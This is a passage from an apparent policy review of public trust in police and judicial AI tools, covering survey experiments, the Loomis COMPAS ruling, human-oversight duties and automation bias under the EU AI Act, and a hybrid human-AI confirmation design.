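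Republicans preferred predictive policing to software that looks for police misconduct, and Democrats leaned the other way. Yet strong Democrats supported both tools more than strong Republicans did. Their support for predictive policing averaged 2.99, compared with 2.70 among strong Republicans, although Democrats felt about 16 points colder toward the police on a 100-point scale. Schiff and colleagues suggest that Democrats like AI more in general, or would rather risk a biased algorithm than a biased officer.

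In *Who Trusts the Algorithm?*, by contrast, conservatives were more supportive of all thirteen police tools. The surveys used different samples and questions, and one measured party while the other measured political orientation. American politics also changed between the two surveys. A police chief should not assume that either pattern will last.

Relative to software that checks officers, predictive policing got less support from Black respondents than from other respondents (p = 0.049). If there were really no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 4.9% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly on trust, taxes or data sharing in the same comparison. This is weak evidence of a racial difference, because four independent tests would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck. The answers to the four questions were related,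 which would make that chance somewhat lower.

### What the police say about a tool

Police forces can choose how they describe a tool, and some survey experiments test whether the description affects public support. Przeszlowski and Guerette, in *Public perceptions on police use of information technologies*, ran a randomised experiment using written scenarios about real-time crime centres, where staff bring together live information for officers. They also wrote a three-page briefing on the subject for police readers, *How Police Messaging Shapes Public Support for Technology* (2026). *Assessing Public Support of Gunshot Detection Technology Through a Framing Survey Experiment* (2025) similarly tests whether different messages can change support for microphones that detect gunfire.

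A message can raise support without telling people anything useful, so experiments on messages need careful interpretation. If support rises after a force says that a tool "helps officers save lives", the public still hasn't learned how often the tool is wrong. That support could also disappear when a newspaper reports a false arrest. A stronger experiment would give some readers the slogan, some the error rate and some both, to test whether the slogan still raised support among people who knew the error rate.

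Telling people about a tool can also reduce their trust in the police. Schiff and colleagues cite an experiment by Merola and colleagues (2019) whose participants had high trust in the police. Those who were told about licence plate readers expressed significantly less trust than those who were not. Police who say nothing about a tool may therefore keep trust that they would lose if people knew about it.

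### Explanations and openness

The Dutch police have an online tool that advises people who think they are victims of internet fraud whether to file a report. In *Trust in algorithmic recommendations*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2021) built a mock version for 717 people to use. Everyone received the same recommendation, and some also received an explanation of how the system worked, why it made that recommendation, or both. All participants then decided whether to file a report.

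Any explanation raised trust considerably, and the type of explanation made little difference. In a second experiment with 1,005 people, instructions on what to do next raised trust a little more. The published version, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), adds that explanations made people more likely to follow the recommendation. It suggests that people may respond to the effort of explaining, regardless of the explanation's content.

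This fits procedural justice theory, which holds that people care whether an authority listens to them and explains itself. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) used it in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* to predict that people would trust automated decisions more if the algorithm was open to inspection and its decisions came with reasons.

But an explanation that works whatever it contains could also encourage automation bias. If the Dutch tool wrongly told a fraud victim not to file a report, a polite explanation might persuade the victim to give up. Because everyone saw the same recommendation, the experiments cannot show whether explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. Explanations did not help people do this in Mehrotra and colleagues' study of crime forecasts.

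The review *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* describes an experiment by Lee-Geiller in which people approved more of policies made with AI when officials had also consulted citizens. In the same study, very detailed information about how the AI worked sometimes confused people and backfired.

Openness can also increase trust indirectly. Nieuwenhuizen's doctoral thesis, summarised in Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, concludes that public bodies often improve their algorithms when they have to let outsiders examine them. An experiment lasting a few minutes can measure how readers react to an explanation, but not whether the police fixed a bad tool because they expected to have to explain it publicly.

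### Two accounts of how trust forms

People might judge a police tool by its features, such as its accuracy, its openness and whether it treats groups equally. If so, a force could earn trust by buying better software and publishing the test results. Or people might know so little about the tool that they judge it by what they already think of the police, in which case a careful force and a careless one could get very different reactions to the same software.

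Schiff and colleagues' results mostly favour the second account. Changing the agency's name changed trust even though the tool stayed the same, and admitting a lack of expertise had no effect. Schiff and colleagues also cite work by König and colleagues and by Wenzelburger and colleagues in which openness and actual performance mattered much less than expected. Wenzelburger and colleagues found that people's views depended partly on their trust in whoever used the algorithm.

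In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, participants who thought judges trusted AI were more likely to trust it themselves, especially Black participants. Participants may have taken judges' confidence as evidence about a tool they could not assess themselves.

Hobson and colleagues' hotspot story supports the first account. The same inspector made the same decision with the same result, but readers trusted the decision much less when it came from an algorithm. Their opinion of the police alone cannot explain that difference. In a January 2026 survey by researchers at the University of Reading, almost 80% of people in England and Wales were comfortable with police searching watchlists by face recognition, but only about 55% trusted the police to use the technology responsibly. At least about a quarter were therefore comfortable with the tool but did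 not trust the police to use it responsibly, which would be odd if people judged the tool only by who uses it.

Both accounts leave out people's attitude to AI in general. Readers of the hotspot story learned that an algorithm was used but not how well it worked, so they may have judged it by what they already thought of algorithms, perhaps including the one that had lowered exam grades. Strong Democrats' support for predictive policing is also easier to explain by their attitude to AI than by their attitude to the police. Guler and colleagues found that feelings about AI and confidence in law enforcement each predicted support, as one would expect if people draw on both.

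The Dutch results fit either account. An explanation is a feature of the tool, but if its content makes no difference, people may be taking it as a sign of how the police treat them.

To separate the accounts, researchers could ask people how much they trust the police, then describe a face recognition tool to all of them a week later, randomly varying whether it picks the wrong person in 1 or 20 of every 100 searches. If people judge features, the higher error rate should lower trust by a similar amount among people who trust the police and people who don't. If people extend their view of the police, earlier trust should predict the answers well and the error rate should barely matter. Schiff and colleagues measured feelings toward the police only after people had read the story, which could have changed those feelings.

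### A promise of human review

Londoners and other poll respondents say they want humans to make the important decisions. To test whether a promise of human review raises trust, an experiment needs three groups. The first reads about a decision made by a person, the second about one made by an AI system, and the third about one made by a person acting on the AI's suggestion. Comparing the third group with the second shows the effect of adding a person, and comparing it with the first shows the effect of adding AI.

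*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) used this design to study European politics, not policing. It compared decisions by politicians, by an automated system, and by politicians who followed up the system's suggestions. It asked about three kinds of legitimacy: whether citizens have a say, whether the process is sound and whether the results are good. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, a review, reports that people see an automated system as illegitimate when it is the only decision-maker. Adding a person would avoid that objection, but this may not apply to policing, because a detective checking a face match has a very different task from a politician weighing a policy.

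Hobson and colleagues' experiment suggests that involving a person is not enough to secure trust. The inspector in the hotspot story was responsible for the decision, yet readers still distrusted it when the inspector relied on an algorithm. The story did not suggest that the inspector had checked the algorithm's output, so the experiment did not test whether promising such a check would help. What the person does probably matters too. According to *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, views of fairness are likely to vary considerably depending on whether people can step in at any point or help design a system and then monitor it.

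A human decision-maker also gives the public someone to blame. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* cites experiments in which people blamed judges more for sentencing mistakes made with AI advice than for those made without it. Official advice seemed to protect Kentucky's judges from blame, but a tool that a judge chooses to consult may increase it. Judges may also expect advice to protect them more than it does.

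A police force can truthfully promise that "an officer checks every match" whether its officers catch 90 of every 100 false matches or only 30. People who hear the promise learn that a check exists, but not how well it works. The Dutch results and the indifference to an agency's expertise make it plausible that many people would respond to the promise alone.

Researchers could test this by telling some people only that an officer checks each match, and telling others how often such checks fail. The failure rate could come from Agudo and colleagues' experiment, in which wrong AI ratings led people to give up correct answers. If learning the failure rate removed the extra trust, people would be responding to the quality of the review. If it did not, a police force could gain trust from a check that rarely catches errors.

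### Short stories and lasting opinions

Participants in these experiments have little time and nothing at stake. Hobson and colleagues paid £0.88 each, at a rate of £6.02 an hour, which implies about nine minutes for the whole task, and no participant faced a search. A written story also leaves out the officer's tone, the onlookers and the delay, which someone stopped in the street because of a false alert will notice. Schiff and colleagues asked about higher taxes and personal data to make answers more realistic, but participants who said yes did not have to give up any money or data.

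In a short text, one phrase also has to convey several things. "Your local sheriff" means someone nearby, an elected official and often a Republican. Different wording could change which of these readers think of, and so change the size of the effect. Hobson and colleagues recommend more realistic methods, such as virtual reality, or discussions in which people hear the arguments before they answer.

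The samples also limit the conclusions. Hobson and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific; two-thirds were women and more than half were under 35. Both their study and that of Schiff and colleagues took place before most people had used a chatbot. Experience with AI's mistakes may since have changed what people think of when they read the word "algorithm".

Hobson et al. and Schiff et al. measured opinions right after people read the story, when its effect was probably strongest. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa et al., 2026), an experiment on AI-written police reports, left 24 hours between showing people an accurate summary of an incident and the next stage. Experiments on trust could ask the same people again a month later, when some might have forgotten the story and others might have read about a wrongful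 arrest in their own town.

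## Legal duties of human oversight and tests of remedies

Judges in Wisconsin may consider a risk score when sentencing someone, but they must also give reasons for the sentence that do not depend on the score. This is a form of human oversight, which means that a person must be able to check, reject or stop an AI system's output. Oversight protects a defendant only if the person uses that power when the output is wrong, and many people in the experiments failed to do so.

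### Risk scores at sentencing

The Wisconsin rule comes from the state Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a case about COMPAS. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

A report prepared for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that rated Loomis as high risk on all three scales. It also stated that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor argued that they should count anyway, and the judge cited them when ruling out probation. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

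He appealed on the grounds that he could not examine the company's secret formula, that the score described a group and not him, and that it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments but limited how judges can use the scores. Judges may use them to help divert low-risk people from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score cannot be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe.

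These uses are hard to separate in practice, because a judge who thinks supervision would be unsafe will usually choose prison. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge had also relied on the seriousness of the crime and on Loomis's record. The judge said the sentence would have been the same without the scores. Nobody can check whether that is true, and Kennedy and colleagues found that people's explanations often did not match how they had used advice.

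The court also required every sentencing report that contains COMPAS scores to carry these cautions:

- The company has treated its method as a trade secret, so the court does not know how it weighs each factor.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk.
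- The scores compare defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated them on Wisconsin's population.
- The developers designed COMPAS for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

All five concern the tool, and none mentions a judge's tendency to over-rely on it. None gives an error rate either, so a judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate minority offenders does not learn whether to treat a Black defendant's 8 as a 7 or a 4. The corrections department gave its own staff more concrete guidance, telling them to expect to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases. A court could compare its judges' override rate with that figure, although judges could match it and still override the wrong scores.

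### Who must oversee AI in the European Union

The EU's AI Act deals with over-reliance more directly. Its rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias.

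The Act places this duty on the provider, the company that develops the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, the court or police force that uses the system. The version published before the July 2026 amendments requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

In courts, the high-risk category covers systems intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. One example from the European Commission is software that drafts decisions in small claims. No exception applies to this software because it contributes so directly to the decision.

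Other systems can avoid the high-risk category if the provider concludes that they pose no significant risk. One exception covers some tools that are not meant to replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* objects that automation bias could give such a tool unintended influence. For example, a judge might change a sound ruling because software flagged it as unusual. The oversight rule would not apply, because the provider had already judged the system not to be high-risk.

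### Checking a face match twice

As an extra safeguard for face recognition, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. But this requirement does not apply to police or border forces where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it may be missing when a false match could lead to an arrest.

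The two checks may also be less independent than they sound. According to the explanatory text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, one of the two people can be the system's operator, and an automatic log of both confirmations can be enough. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 30 of every 100 false matches, both will confirm 9 of them if their mistakes are unrelated, but 30 if the second reviewer always agrees with the first. Howard and colleagues found that an earlier decision about two faces influenced how similar people judged the faces to be, so the true figure would probably be between 9 and 30 if the second reviewer knew the first one's answer.

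Under Article 26, police who use face recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect must also get permission from a judge or a similar authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need permission to identify a potential suspect for the first time from objective facts directly linked to the crime. That exception would probably cover the search in Martin Cole's case, since the police had a picture of the burglar but no name.

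Police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position "based solely" on the match. This would rule out an arrest with no other evidence. It might not have protected Christopher Gatlin, because the detectives also had an identification from the victim, even though they had steered the victim towards it.

### The delay to 2027 and 2030

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the start date for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Systems on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

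The exemption also covers new copies of an old system. A police force could therefore buy face recognition software in 2029 and use it without these safeguards until August 2030, if the company first sold that version before December 2027 and has not significantly changed its design since.

The same law weakened a duty already in force. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July 2026 they have had to "take measures to support" that understanding, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A court could probably comply by offering a course, even if some of its judges learned little from it.

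### Judges who use AI themselves

Brazil has national rules for AI in its courts. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), an article with the same name as Pakistan's chatbot, describes them as similar to the EU's. The rules ban some uses, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits, and require safeguards for those classed as high-risk. Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who served on the working group for regulating generative AI in the country's courts, so the article's favourable view of the rules is partly an insider's.

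Ferrari and her co-authors call the American courts' approach more cautious and fragmented. Jaitley and colleagues' survey showed that policies differ between judges' chambers, so the checks on a draft ruling can depend on which judge gets the case.

The EU's rules clearly cover software built to draft rulings. It is less clear how they would apply to a judge who pastes a case file into a general chatbot, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended use.

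Drafting software may save the most time where errors are easiest to miss. Ferrari and colleagues note that some judges repeatedly write almost identical judgments. A judge who has approved 200 correct drafts in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

### Whether a duty to be aware can be enforced

Regulators cannot inspect awareness, because it is a state of mind. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier warn that companies may treat the awareness duty as a requirement to notify, which they could meet by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. They think the Act should require measures that work, because it demands effective oversight.

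Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the provider does not control many causes of automation bias. The provider can improve the screen and the instructions, but the court decides how many drafts a clerk must check in a day and whether the clerk gets any training. The Act's duties for deployers do not mention automation bias, although Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read it into them. Reducing the clerk's workload might prevent more errors than any warning, but it would not make the clerk more aware of the bias, so it does not clearly fall under the duty.

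Proving a violation would be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony about working conditions is the most practical evidence, and suggest that experts examine when people made their decisions. If a log showed that an officer had confirmed 40 face matches in four minutes, an expert could reasonably conclude that six seconds each was too little for a careful comparison. It would be much harder to show that the officer was biased in a particular case.

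The duty may also shift blame from the organisation to the person overseeing the system. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions. A company that had warned of automation bias could blame the officer who confirmed 40 matches in four minutes, and so could the police force that set that pace. Laux and Ruschemeier reject the argument that a warning is enough to meet the provider's responsibility, but courts are not bound by their view.

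Companies might instead protect themselves by designing systems that encourage people to reject the output. The Act does not mention a bias toward rejecting output. If a judge rejected a correct low-risk score because of this design, a defendant like Cole could stay in jail for no good reason.

### Accountability and the right to contest a decision

Human oversight can be worth having even if the overseer catches few errors. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond AI advice* that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable. Most Londoners in the Police Foundation's poll also wanted humans to make the important decisions.

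A human decision also gives a defendant something to challenge. Wisconsin's appeal courts can overturn a sentence if the judge did not explain the reasons for it. A defendant who thinks the judge relied too heavily on a score can at least argue that the judge's other reasons do not justify the sentence.

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, and a nominal human check may not be enough to comply. In a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that a credit score could itself count as an automated decision if the lender relied on it decisively, even though a person at the lender could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a system could meet the AI Act's oversight rules and still produce automated decisions in this sense. Criminal investigations fall under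 a separate EU directive, so the ruling does not directly cover police face matches.

The argument from accountability is convincing only if defendants find out that AI played a part, and the police complaint against Gatlin did not mention the face search. Article 26 would help by requiring police to record each search in the case file. Even then, a remedy may come too late to spare someone months in jail, as it did for Gatlin.

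### Warnings and explanations

A warning about a tool's limits is meant to make people check its output or give it less weight, but a general warning applies equally to good and bad advice. A specific warning could be more useful. In Kentucky, where a pending case added 7 points to a defendant's score, a notice could have prompted the officer to confirm that the case was still open.

The available tests of warnings are discouraging. Neither the COMPAS experiment's racial bias warning, similar to one of Wisconsin's cautions, nor the information about system errors in *Check the box!* detectably improved people's decisions. None of these participants were acting as judges in real cases. Police made arrests on a face match alone despite written warnings, which shows that a warning can fail, but not how many other arrests it prevented.

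An explanation should help more, because it can show which reason is wrong. If Cole's lawyer could see that 7 of Cole's 14 points came from a pending case, the lawyer could tell the judge that the case had closed. This works only when someone knows a fact that contradicts the explanation. In a small study by Mehrotra and colleagues, explanations of crime forecasts did not improve retired police officers' decisions. In a study of dermatologists that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, adding an explanation to the AI's diagnosis did not make the doctors more accurate.

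### Judging first, training and written reasons

In Agudo and colleagues' experiment, many members of the public gave up correct answers once they saw a wrong rating, although deciding before seeing the advice should limit anchoring. The first answer may still be useful as a record. If a judge wrote "release" before seeing a high-risk score and then set money bail, a defence lawyer could ask what had changed.

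Training could teach people which errors to expect and how to find them. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025) proposes, but does not test, a questionnaire that courts and law firms could use to assess a tool's bias, its explanations and the time it really saves. The Pakistani trial tested training with working judges. The training changed which tasks they gave the chatbot, but the researchers did not measure how many of the chatbot's errors the judges accepted.

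Written reasons could make a judge return to the facts of the case, and they leave a record for an appeal. But requiring them only when a judge overrides the tool, as Kentucky did, may increase over-reliance by making agreement easier. Requiring them for every decision would remove that incentive, though it would take more time.

The content of the reasons matters too, since a stock phrase such as "flight risk" could describe almost any defendant. If the form required a detective to name evidence against Cole that did not come from the face match, directly or through a line-up, it would be harder to fill in without investigating. Stated reasons can also leave out what influenced a judge, as in the war crimes experiment. Kentucky's law changed several things at once, so its records cannot isolate the effect of requiring a reason.

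### A second person to break ties

Berger and colleagues studied a "hybrid confirmation tree", which does not depend on anyone's ability to judge advice. A person and an AI system each decide a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; if not, a second person decides.

The researchers tested this on ten existing datasets, not in a workplace. Using more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, they calculated what the results would have been if the answers had been combined in this way. They then compared these results with those of people who had received the AI's advice and made the final decision themselves.

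The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), and most of it came from disagreements. The table shows 100 typical cases, based on the average rates that Berger and colleagues report.

| Type of disagreement | Cases | Right when the first person sees the advice | Right when a second person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
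| AI right, first person wrong | 21 | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| **Total** | **34** | **17.5** | **21.0** |

When correct AI advice contradicted people's own answer, they adopted it only 34% of the time. A second person, deciding alone, gave the correct answer 71% of the time. The tree therefore mainly reduces under-reliance.

When the AI is wrong, using a second person does worse than ordinary advice. In the table, people who saw wrong advice gave up a correct answer in 2.6 cases, while the second person overruled a correct first answer in 6.9 cases. The second person never saw the AI's answer, so they did not over-rely on it, but a defendant would suffer the same error.

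The overall gain thus depends on how often the AI is right, which was 77% of the time in these cases. The tree's accuracy was 10.4 points higher than that of ordinary advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points lower when it was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, the tree would be less accurate than ordinary advice if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time.

The tree also needs capable people. In 16 comparisons with AI advice that came with explanations, the tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from spotting fake hotel reviews, which people working alone did correctly only 51% of the time. This is a concern for bail, because most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm when they disagreed with it. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the tie-breaking role to the best decision-makers,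 who are needed in only a minority of cases.

That minority ranged from 22% to 49% across the datasets. A court using the tree in Dane County would have needed a second judge for about 30% of defendants, judging by how often the judge there disagreed with the PSA when not shown its advice.

One dataset concerned predictions of rearrest, but the professionals Berger and colleagues describe were doctors, not judges or police officers. The people who served as tie-breakers in the calculation also did not know they were breaking a tie. A junior judge who knew that a senior colleague had disagreed with the software might side with the colleague.

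The arrangement fits bail decisions imperfectly because they have no simple right answer. If the first judge's decision differs from the PSA's recommendation because each rests on a different level of acceptable risk, the second judge settles a question of policy, and the defendant's freedom may depend on which judge is available.

Face searches are a worse fit, because a detective usually has no suspect until the software supplies one. A reviewer could still compare the candidates without knowing their scores or a colleague's choice. But if an innocent man looks so much like the burglar that both the software and the reviewer pick him, nobody will call a second person.
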